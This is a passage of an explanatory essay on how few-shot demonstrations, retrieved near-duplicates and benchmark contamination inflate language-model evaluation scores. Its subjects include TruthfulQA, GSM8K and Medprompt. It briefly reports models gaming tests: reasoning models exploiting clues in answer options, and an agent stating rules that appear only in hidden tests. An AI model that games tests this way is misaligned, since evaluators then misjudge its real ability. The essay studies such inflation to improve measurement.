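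In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, a small open model, using 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, or about 41, as demonstrations. For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, without showing it a list of options, and counted the question as correct if a true answer ranked first. To grade written answers, they used GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict human ratings.

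| Model and format | Without TruthfulQA examples | With TruthfulQA examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, multiple choice | 29.5 | 43.7 (10 examples) | 14.2 |
| Chinchilla, multiple choice | 43.6 | 58.5 (5 examples) | 14.9 |
| Chinchilla, multiple choice | 43.6 | 66.7 (10 examples) | 23.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, multiple choice | 25.7 | 32.5 (about 41 examples) | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, written answers, true | 31.6 | 49.5 (about 41 examples) | 17.9 |
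| LLaMA-7B, written answers, true × informative | 30.5 | 49.5 (about 41 examples) | 19.0 |

These gains are large enough to hide a real difference between models if a comparison gives them different numbers of demonstrations. Gopher with ten demonstrations matched Chinchilla with none, but Chinchilla led by 14.1 points when neither model had any and by 23.0 when both had ten. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier result from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, where a prompt with 50 TruthfulQA examples did much better than training the model on human feedback.

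The LLaMA-7B results count against one part of the suspected mechanism, that the model improved by declining to answer. The last row is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. With demonstrations, it equals the score for truthfulness alone, so nearly all the true answers must have been informative. The model may still have improved by debunking, because "nothing in particular happens" counts as both true and informative.

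An automatic judge, GPT-judge, produced these figures, and it may have treated the two conditions differently. Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-judge favoured any method, which they attribute to their intervention hardly changing the style of the answers. Demonstrations can easily change a model's style, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. GPT-judge's training data included TruthfulQA's reference answers, so the judge might give higher scores to answers written in the same style.

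Even if every figure in the table is exact, a higher TruthfulQA score shows only that the examples help on that benchmark. The score would rise whether the model became more careful about facts in general or only learned to expect trick questions.

The benefit in everyday use could also be small if traps are rare. Suppose that 5% of the questions people ask an assistant are traps, and that ten demonstrations improve its accuracy on these by 23.1 points, as they did for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA. Its overall accuracy would rise by only 1.2 points. If the demonstrations also made it reject true premises in 2% of the other questions, and it would have answered that 2% correctly without them, its overall accuracy would instead fall by 0.7 points. Lin and colleagues warn that scores on TruthfulQA may over- or underestimate how truthful a deployed system is, because the questions did not come from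 such a system.

### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice scores have a further problem because the options contain clues to the answers. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, 2025, published under Turner's pseudonym TurnTrout). The tree looks for the odd one out and eliminates options that paraphrase each other. For example, if three options predict different kinds of joint damage from cracking your knuckles and one says that nothing happens, the last is probably right.

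Ten solved questions could teach a model to look for the option that is unlike the others. This might explain part of Gopher's gain, since DeepMind showed it all the options. It can't explain LLaMA-7B's gain on written answers, because that model had no options to compare.

The TruthfulQA team responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar length and format where possible. They think past scores are probably valid, because almost all models did better with two options than with the original five or six. They argue that capable models should have done better with more options if the extra ones had given useful clues.

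This argument is weaker than it looks, because a guess is also more likely to be right with two options than with five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If it could always rule out two wrong options as paraphrases, its five-option score would rise to 73%. A model could therefore exploit the clues on every question it didn't know and still score higher with two options. The team still recommends the new version, in case future models exploit the clues.

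That caution seems justified. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, finds that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting answer options. A UK government test suite still uses the multiple-choice format. Its page for *TruthfulQA*, updated in February 2026, has an example prompt that lists four options and asks for a letter.

The new version also contains clues to which answers are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It was right 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cite *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which a small language model fine-tuned on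 the answers alone reached 83%.

The most useful feature was the number of negations. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Someone who picked the answer that opens with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would be right 50 + (25 − 6)/2 = 59.5% of the time. A few demonstrations could suggest this rule. Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a question about a misconception, so not every use of the pattern is cheating.

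### Evidence of transfer

A direct way to test the suspicion is to put TruthfulQA examples before questions from another source. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or make false claims about them, but they sometimes answer correctly.

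The researchers had each model answer TruthfulQA questions and kept only the answers that another model judged correct. They then placed 16 of these, chosen at random, in the prompt before each of 90 questions on censored topics. Another model rated the replies for accuracy and completeness. The examples made two Qwen3 models more honest. They also reduced false claims and refusals in three larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

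The transferred gain here is clearly positive, but the content of the examples probably explains little of it. When Casademunt and colleagues instead filled the prompt with replies to random chat requests, honesty also rose notably. They conclude that most of the effect comes from filling the context with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. More examples did not always help, and for Qwen3-32B the benefit began to shrink at 32 examples.

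The experiment also differs from the case that worried Lin and colleagues, because the Qwen3 models had learned to withhold facts, whereas GPT-3 repeated errors from its training text. The rating penalised evasive answers, so a model that had only learned to decline to answer would have scored badly. But a habit of debunking might have gone unnoticed, because the test contained no everyday questions whose obvious answer is correct.

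Li and colleagues tested transfer to more ordinary questions, but with a different method. Their technique uses labelled TruthfulQA answers to find directions in the model's internal activations that separate true statements from false ones. It then pushes the activations in those directions while the model writes. They applied the directions found on TruthfulQA to three other datasets:

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B | With the intervention | Gain |
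|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (queries to Google) | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

On TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice questions, the intervention raised the score by 3.1 points in the researchers' main comparison of directions, which is similar to the gains elsewhere. TruthfulQA's labels evidently carry some information useful on other tests. However, Natural Questions and TriviaQA resembled TruthfulQA in requiring the model to avoid a tempting falsehood, because the researchers had GPT-4 write the most plausible false answer it could. They also did not test few-shot prompts on these datasets, and a model might use 41 examples in its prompt quite differently from a direction added to its activations.

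Namjoo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a system can learn something other than truthfulness from TruthfulQA. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models to distinguish the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. They then tested the classifiers on two new sets of 131 pairs. One set covered misconceptions, and its false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. The other set contained factual questions on neutral topics, with answers written naturally.

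The nine classifiers' accuracy ranged from 27% to 63% on the set with reversed cues and from 53% to 68% on the natural set. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27% on the reversed set, far below guessing, so it must have relied heavily on the cues. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on a version of TruthfulQA with weaker cues, five of the nine improved significantly on the reversed set, and none changed significantly on the natural set.

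The shortcut therefore lowered scores substantially when someone deliberately reversed the cues, but not measurably on ordinary questions. With only 131 pairs, the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points. These classifiers were also trained on hundreds of pairs, while a language model with ten examples in its prompt has less opportunity to learn the cues. Still, the experiments with planted cues showed that a handful of demonstrations can be enough.

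### Trap or clarification?

There is also an argument for using the few-shot scores. TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so claims that are true only within a tradition or a story count as false. People don't always apply this standard. Someone who asks how to fend off a vampire may want to hear about stakes and garlic. A model trained only to continue text can't determine whether the question comes from a fantasy novel or an encyclopedia, and a few examples would make this clear. On this view, the examples specify the tester's standard of truth, and the score without them is too low.

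GPT-3's results give this view some support, since its share of true answers ranged from 12.5% to 58.1% depending on the prompt, while its knowledge stayed the same. The TruthfulQA team likewise writes that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", which developers can instil by further training. Models without that training score well below chat models that do equally well on general benchmarks. Such training need not add much knowledge. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. Demonstrations might give some of the same orientation to a model that lacks it.

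If the examples only clarified the standard, however, a clear instruction should work about as well. When told to avoid myths, GPT-3 gave more true answers, but hardly any more that were both true and informative. LLaMA-7B gave many more answers that were both when it was shown TruthfulQA examples. The examples may have explained the standard better than an instruction could, or they may have taught the model to debunk myths. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the results come from different models and different judges, and the original GPT-3 was poor at following instructions.

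Both explanations may be partly right. A few-shot score is a reasonable estimate of how well a model can avoid misconceptions when the prompt makes clear that literal truth is wanted, but it poorly predicts how truthful the model will be with members of the public, whose prompts don't include ten examples of corrected myths. For that purpose, Lin and colleagues were right to keep TruthfulQA questions out of the prompt, whether or not the examples teach a bad habit.

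Their stronger suspicion, that the improvement doesn't carry over to real tasks, is still largely untested. Casademunt and colleagues put TruthfulQA examples before other questions but found that unrelated chats had much of the same effect. Li and colleagues used ordinary questions but no demonstrations, and Namjoo and colleagues used trained classifiers.

Lin and colleagues have already written questions that would allow a better test. To check that the wording of TruthfulQA questions was not what confused GPT-3, they changed one to three words in them to remove the trap. For example, they changed "Where did fortune cookies originate?" to ask about chocolate chip cookies. GPT-3 wrongly answered China to the first question and correctly answered the United States to the second. An experimenter could ask a model these control questions with no demonstrations, with TruthfulQA examples and with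 ordinary trivia examples. If TruthfulQA examples made the model deny that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States, they would have taught it to expect traps. If accuracy on the control questions held steady while the TruthfulQA score rose, the case for clarification would be much stronger.

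## Overlap between demonstrations and test items

The demonstrations discussed so far resemble the test items in topic, labels or style, but the model still has to work out each answer. Sometimes, though, the training set contains a test item itself or a close copy with the same answer, and a prompt that includes it as a demonstration gives the model the answer.

### What each kind of overlap gives away

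| Overlap | Demonstration | Test question | What the model can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical item | Where are cone cells located in the eye? → retina | Where are cone cells located in the eye? | The whole answer |
| Paraphrase | Where are cone cells located in the eye? → retina | Where are the cones in the eye located? | The whole answer, if the model recognises the match |
| Same template | 3 pens cost £2 each. What is the total? → £6 | 4 cups cost £5 each. What is the total? | The method |
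| Same document, database or author | A database query that writes a country as "USA" | Another question about the same table | A fact or habit that supplies part of the answer |

A demonstration that shares a template with a test item can also reveal the whole answer, if the two differ only in a detail that doesn't affect it. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, using many variants of each trap. Because the variants share a semantic core, the researchers put each family of variants entirely in either the development set or the test set. Chang and Fosler-Lussier's template filter served the same purpose in their database experiments.

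A filter has to check for each kind of overlap separately. *FocusMem* (2026) describes a system that uses stored records of earlier tasks to operate graphical interfaces. The system excludes any record that matches the current task by identifier, annotated instance, or instruction template. A search for identical text would find only the kind of overlap in the first row of the table above.

### How retrieval makes overlap routine

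Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random, so a twin rarely reached the prompt. Many later systems use retrieval instead, and choose different demonstrations for each question:

1. A small model, the encoder, turns every question in the training pool into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. The encoder does the same for the test question.
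3. The system finds the training questions with the closest embeddings, perhaps five of them, and puts them in the prompt with their answers.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains one near-duplicate of the test question. Five demonstrations drawn at random have a 0.05% chance (5 in 10,000) of including it. Retrieving the five items most similar to the test question would include it nearly every time, because it is the closest item in the pool.

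If 8% of the test items have twins, and the model would otherwise get 70% of them right, copying can correct at most the remaining 30%. That adds up to 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 points to the score. With random demonstrations, the same twins would add about a thousandth of a point. More generally:

**most that copying can add = share of items with twins × (100 − score on those items without the twin)**

### How common twins are

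The share of test questions with twins in the training data can be much higher than 8%. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three popular datasets. For each test question, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that paraphrased the test question and had the same answer.

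In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, compared with 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. None of the three datasets contained an exact duplicate, so a filter for identical questions would have removed nothing. The overlap arose because the datasets' creators split the questions at random between training and test sets, and people often ask a search engine the same thing in slightly different words.

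Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on questions with and without overlap. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads Wikipedia passages first) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
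| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer to the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The system in the last row matches BART without using a language model to answer the questions. The first three systems were fine-tuned on the training questions rather than shown them in a prompt. Questions that people ask repeatedly may also be easier, which would explain some of the gap between the columns. But the last row shows how often a prompt can reveal the answer when it includes the nearest training question.

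### Whether models copy

A demonstration that matches the test item raises the score only if the model uses it. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Z-ICL* by including the test item itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. The task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative.

| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J gives the same label | GPT-NeoX gives the same label |
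|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The second row is clearer evidence of copying, because a model could choose the right label without copying it from the prompt. GPT-J got about 16% of these reviews wrong with ordinary demonstrations, and 74% wrong when the prompt included the same review with the wrong label.

The models did not always copy the twin's label, though. A correctly labelled twin raised GPT-J's accuracy from about 84% to 91%, removing roughly 40% of its errors. At that rate, the invented test above would gain about 1 point from its twins instead of 2.4. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are small by current standards, and a stronger model might copy more reliably, or might answer correctly despite a wrong label.

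Models also follow demonstrations that are merely similar to the test item. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did little harm on randomly chosen demonstrations but much more on those most similar to the test item. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar conclusion with four models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. They took all five demonstrations from wrong classes, and accuracy fell further when these were the examples most similar to the test item than when they were chosen at random.

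The same study helps explain why retrieval normally works. Random demonstrations mainly taught the models which labels to use and how to write them. Retrieved ones helped them choose between labels, because most had the test review's correct label and the models tended to follow it. Following these labels also works on new reviews, since reviews that read alike usually express the same opinion. It inflates the score only to the extent that test reviews have closer matches in the pool than new reviews would.

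In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) found that retrieved demonstrations gave about 3% higher accuracy than random ones on unaltered data, but made models more vulnerable to attacks on the demonstrations.

### Early gains from retrieval

The best-known early test of retrieval, *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), used the same three question sets that Lewis and colleagues audited. It compared random demonstrations with those nearest to each test question, using 64 per prompt, or 10 for TriviaQA. The last column below applies the copying formula to the paper's scores and the measured paraphrase rates, on the assumption that questions with a paraphrase are as hard for GPT-3 as the others.

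| Dataset | Questions with a paraphrase | Random | Retrieved | Gain | Most that copying could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 28.6 | 41.6 | 13.0 | 23.2 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 41.0 | 50.2 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 59.2 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 13.7 |

Copying could therefore explain every gain in the table, though it does not have to. TriviaQA had the most paraphrases but the smallest gain, perhaps because GPT-3 could already answer often-repeated trivia questions.

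Three examples in the paper show three different kinds of help:

- Asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, GPT-3 answered correctly after a demonstration that asked the same thing and gave "The Persian style of architecture". This is a twin.
- Asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, it correctly answered Olympia after a demonstration about the statue of Zeus at Olympia. The demonstration asked something else but contained the answer.
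- Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, it named Melvil Dewey, after demonstrations in which "where did it come from" meant "who invented it". With random demonstrations, it had named the Library of Congress.

Only the third kind of help would work equally well on a question with no similar question in the pool. Liu and colleagues found that copying answers from the nearest questions, without GPT-3, scored only 24.0 on Natural Questions, and they conclude that retrieval and the model work together. That is true, but a model that copies the answer when a demonstration nearly duplicates the question, and otherwise uses its own knowledge, would also beat either one alone.

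Their other experiments give better evidence that retrieval can help without near-duplicates. In one, GPT-3 wrote sentences describing tables and was scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference. Retrieval raised the score by 16.6 points on tables that shared many column headings with the training set, and still raised it by 7.3 on tables that shared none.

In another experiment, the test items were IMDB movie reviews and the demonstrations came from a different dataset, SST-2. Retrieving demonstrations instead of choosing them at random raised GPT-3's accuracy from 88.0% to 92.0%. The majority label of the retrieved examples was right only half the time, no better than guessing, so GPT-3 can't have gained those 4 points by copying labels. The size of the gain is uncertain because accuracy with random demonstrations had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

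### Medprompt and later models

Retrieval became prominent again in 2023 through Medprompt, a prompting method from Microsoft. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, from 81.4% with five fixed demonstrations to 90.2%.

Medprompt retrieves the five nearest training questions, each with an explanation that GPT-4 wrote in advance. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times with the options in different orders, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. The researchers added these components one at a time. Written-out reasoning contributed 3.4 points, while few-shot prompting and the vote over shuffled options contributed 2.2 each. Choosing demonstrations by similarity contributed less than any of these, so even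 if all of its benefit came from near-duplicates of test questions, most of Medprompt's improvement would remain. The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend on the order in which they added the components.

"Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?" warns that a prompt with a "lookup table" of benchmark questions would do much better on those questions than on new ones. To guard against this, the researchers set aside a random 20% of each test and did not look at it while designing their method. GPT-4 scored 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest.

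This is good evidence that they did not tune the prompt to particular questions, but it can't show whether test questions have twins in the training pool. A random 20% of the test should have about the same proportion of questions with twins as the other 80%, so retrieval would help equally on both.

Another step in Medprompt probably limits copying, though that wasn't its purpose. GPT-4 first answers every training question, and the system discards those it gets wrong, because a wrong answer means the explanation is faulty. If GPT-4 can't answer a test question, it will often get the twin wrong too, which keeps the twin out of the pool. The twins that remain mostly match test questions that GPT-4 could have answered without them.

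Few-shot prompting may matter less for newer models. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did better on medical questions without Medprompt than GPT-4 did with it, and that few-shot prompting made o1-preview perform worse.

Retrieving similar demonstrations made almost no difference to scores in a more recent test with images. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (*FEWMMBENCH*, 2026) tested 26 open models on nine tasks, such as counting objects and judging where they are. For each of 250 questions per task, they retrieved the eight most similar items from the remaining pool. Nearly all models scored about the same with these as with random demonstrations on nearly all tasks.

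This result is compatible with those for GPT-3. The models tested here had at most 9 billion parameters, and those with instruction tuning gained little from demonstrations of any kind. Similar pictures also need not share an answer, since one street scene may contain three cars and a very similar one four. If the pool contained few near-duplicates of test items, the models had few answers to copy. Still, the result shows that we can't assume retrieving similar demonstrations raises every few-shot score.

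### Attempts to remove duplicates

Liu, Nori, Long, Dogan and their colleagues do not mention removing near-duplicates when they describe how they chose demonstrations. In *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from their training pools. While training their retriever, they also dropped any retrieved example identical to the question, to keep the answer from being copied.

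But the WebQuestions pool still had 3,778 questions after this step, as many as the original training set, so deduplication had removed nothing. Yet more than a quarter of the test questions have a paraphrase in the pool. A study can remove duplicates and still leave most of the overlap in place.

### When real users repeat themselves

A deployed system may also have an archive of past cases to search. If its users keep asking the same questions, finding an old answer is useful, and a test that removed every near-duplicate would underestimate the system's performance. The gain from retrieval carries over to deployment if new questions resemble the archive as closely as the test questions resemble the training pool. A random split can make the test questions too similar to the training pool, because it places items from the same day, customer or document in both the training pool and the test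 set.

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this overlap in 1.26 million purchases by the states of California and Washington. The task is to assign each purchase a product code from its description. With a random split, about 61% of the test descriptions in both states also appeared in training. When the test set came from a later period, the overlap was 46% for California and 42% for Washington. Some overlap is realistic because government offices buy the same things repeatedly, but a random split overstates it.

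Gupta compared a system that copies the code of the most similar past purchase with a small fine-tuned transformer of 67 million parameters. The table shows their accuracy on the most detailed codes:

| How the test differs from training | California: copy nearest | California: transformer | Washington: copy nearest | Washington: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 43.0 | 43.8 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
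| No description in both | 34.5 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Later period | 35.2 | 40.4 | 81.3 | 84.9 |
| New suppliers | 28.8 | 32.6 | 83.5 | 85.8 |

On the random split, copying appears to do as well as the transformer. On every other split, the transformer scores 2.3 to 5.9 points higher. Overlap can therefore raise both systems' scores and also hide a difference between them. Gupta also warns against subtracting a standard correction from published results, because the systems' scores fell by different amounts.

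A buyer who knows how often purchases repeat can make a rough forecast. In California, copying was right on 53.0% of repeated descriptions and 29.2% of new ones. If a share s of future purchases are repeats, the expected accuracy is:

**s × 53.0 + (1 − s) × 29.2**

With 46% repeats, this correction gives a score of about 40%, but the actual score on the later period was 35.2%. Later purchases were evidently harder in other ways too, so testing on later data is safer than only correcting for repeats.

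Gupta's commercial product first looks for an exact match in a customer's records and uses a model only when it finds none. Reviewers accepted 32.4% of the model's suggestions, close to the 31.9% and 34.8% that two methods scored on new descriptions in the California data. This supports using the score on new descriptions to predict performance when there is no exact match, although Gupta founded the company that makes the product and nobody else has checked these figures.

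Time-based testing also lowered scores in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), which predicts how soon developers will remove lines of code. The score is concordance, roughly the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the data by file, 0.75 when they kept all lines added in the same batch of changes on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when they tested on a later period. Lines from one batch tend to last for similar lengths of time even when their text differs, so a search for similar wording would have missed this overlap.

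Neither study tested a large language model with retrieved demonstrations. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It tests models that work through a series of tasks and can retrieve their own earlier attempts, along with feedback on whether they succeeded. On simulated household tasks, simple retrieval raised the success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 18% to 74%. On 30 competition mathematics problems from 2025, retrieval raised its accuracy only from 13% to 17%, a difference of one problem.

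A more elaborate version of the method helped most on datasets whose tasks resembled each other. The correlation between similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, across a small number of datasets. The models saw only earlier cases, as they would in use, but the researchers built each series from a single benchmark. An assistant that receives more varied requests would have fewer useful earlier cases to draw on. Its developers could estimate the difference by measuring the distance from each new request to its nearest earlier case, then comparing the results with the same measurement on the benchmark.

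## Comparison with contamination and other leakage

A near-duplicate of the test question in the prompt gives a model the answer at test time, whereas with contamination the model has read the question and its answer during training. Scores can also be raised less directly. Testers can try many prompts on labelled examples from the benchmark and keep the best one, and developers can train a model on large amounts of material for the kind of task in the test.

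| Route | What the model or prompt receives | When | Can outsiders see it? | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched demonstrations | The dataset's format, labels, topics and quirks | During the test | Yes, if the tester publishes the prompts | Demonstrations from another dataset |
| Contamination | Test questions, often with their answers | During training | Rarely, unless the model recites them | New questions written to the same recipe |
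| Choosing prompts with held-out data | Which wording works best on this dataset | Before the test | Only if the testers report what they tried | Choosing with only the few examples the test allows |
| Training on the tested task | Practice at this kind of question | During training | Partly, from descriptions of the training data | Fine-tuning every model on the same task data |

The last remedy removes unfair differences between models, but it leaves their scores high.

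### New questions from an old recipe

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems, in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style to find out whether models had memorised GSM8K. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier.

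Of the 63 models in the main results, Yi-6B-Chat lost the most, falling from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the GSM1k problems. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing. GPT-4o scored 0.2 points lower on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain all of these losses. Math-Shepherd, a model trained for mathematics, lost 7.2 points, yet it assigned the text of the GSM8K test a relatively low probability, which suggests that little of the test was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

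The comparison can't detect any benefit from matched demonstrations. For both sets, the main prompts contained five random problems from GSM8K's training split. Because GSM1k follows GSM8K's recipe, these demonstrations match both. Suppose that a score is the sum of b, what the model would get without help, m, the gain from matched demonstrations, and c, the gain from memorised answers:

- score on old questions = b + m + c
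- score on new questions = b + m
- difference = c

The gain m cancels out, so a model could score the same on both sets even if ten points of each score came from demonstrations that would not help it with maths problems from another source. To measure this gain, a tester has to keep the same questions and change the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues did this too, as a check on their main result. Their second prompt used eight problems from outside GSM8K. The table averages their published scores over 62 models:

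| Demonstrations | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from GSM8K | 57.1 | 54.9 | 2.2 |
| Eight from elsewhere | 57.0 | 55.7 | 1.4 |

On average, models scored 0.1 points higher on GSM8K with the GSM8K demonstrations than with the others, and 0.8 points lower on GSM1k. The two prompts also differed in the number of examples and in how they phrased the answer, which could hide a small benefit from matching. The averages leave out DeepSeekMath, whose GSM8K score rose from 18.7% with the first prompt to 76.0% with the second, presumably because of the answer format.

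Paraphrasing the test questions also fails to reveal what a model gained from the training split. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on known material. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same difference for an ordinary Llama 2 model. After this subtraction, models that had trained on the test questions did 18.7 points better on the original wording. The two models that had trained only on the legitimate training split showed a difference of −1.2 points, or roughly none, so any gain from that split was about equal on both wordings.

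*CoEval* (2026) measures both kinds of gain in one model. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. Its score rose from 62.5% to 100% on those questions and from 53% to 74% on 100 fresh ones. About 21 of the 37.5 points therefore carried over to fresh questions, and the other 16 or so came from memorisation. Replacing old questions with new ones would remove only those 16 points.

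### Contamination in current models

GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retests 2026 frontier models on problems with changed numbers and concludes that they handle elementary arithmetic robustly. If a model can work out nearly all the answers, memorising them cannot raise its score much.

Scores can be inflated more on harder benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions as contaminated and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. The six models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were already a generation or more old.

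*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had to guess hidden parts of benchmark questions. All three succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests that they had seen some of the older questions, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

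*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent figures. The researchers gave four open base models (models not further trained as assistants) prompts containing solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

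Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Recited items counted as wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

The loss is an upper limit on what the recited items added, because the calculation assumes that the model could not have solved any of them by itself. We can partly check this assumption by working out ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not recite:

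| Benchmark | Share of items recited | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (6 problems) |

If ERNIE had solved the recited GSM8K problems at the same rate as the others, its score would have been about 86.5 instead of 91.2. Recall would then have added about 5 points, whereas the recalculated score is 74 points lower than the original. But the model may also have memorised other problems without reproducing them word for word, so 5 points could be too low. Only testing the model on new problems could determine how much recall added.

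This uncertainty also affects the rankings. ERNIE falls from first to last of the four if all its recited items count as wrong, but a correction of about 5 points would leave it near the top. When Xiao and Cheng replaced original questions with paraphrases, none of 47 public models moved by more than three places, and the rank correlation was 0.997. Those models date from about 2023 and 2024. We would expect this result if contamination had helped them all equally, or if it had hardly helped any of them.

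Qin and colleagues reran a test of AI agents that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. Altering a task can also make it harder, which could explain some of the drop. Another benchmark gave a more specific sign of exposure. On 9 of its 63 tasks, an automatic judge found that the model had stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did this on one task.

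### Choosing a prompt with held-out examples

A tester can raise a score without any contamination by trying different prompt wordings and keeping the best. If the tester compares them on hundreds of labelled examples, the "five-shot" result depends on those examples as well as the five in the prompt.

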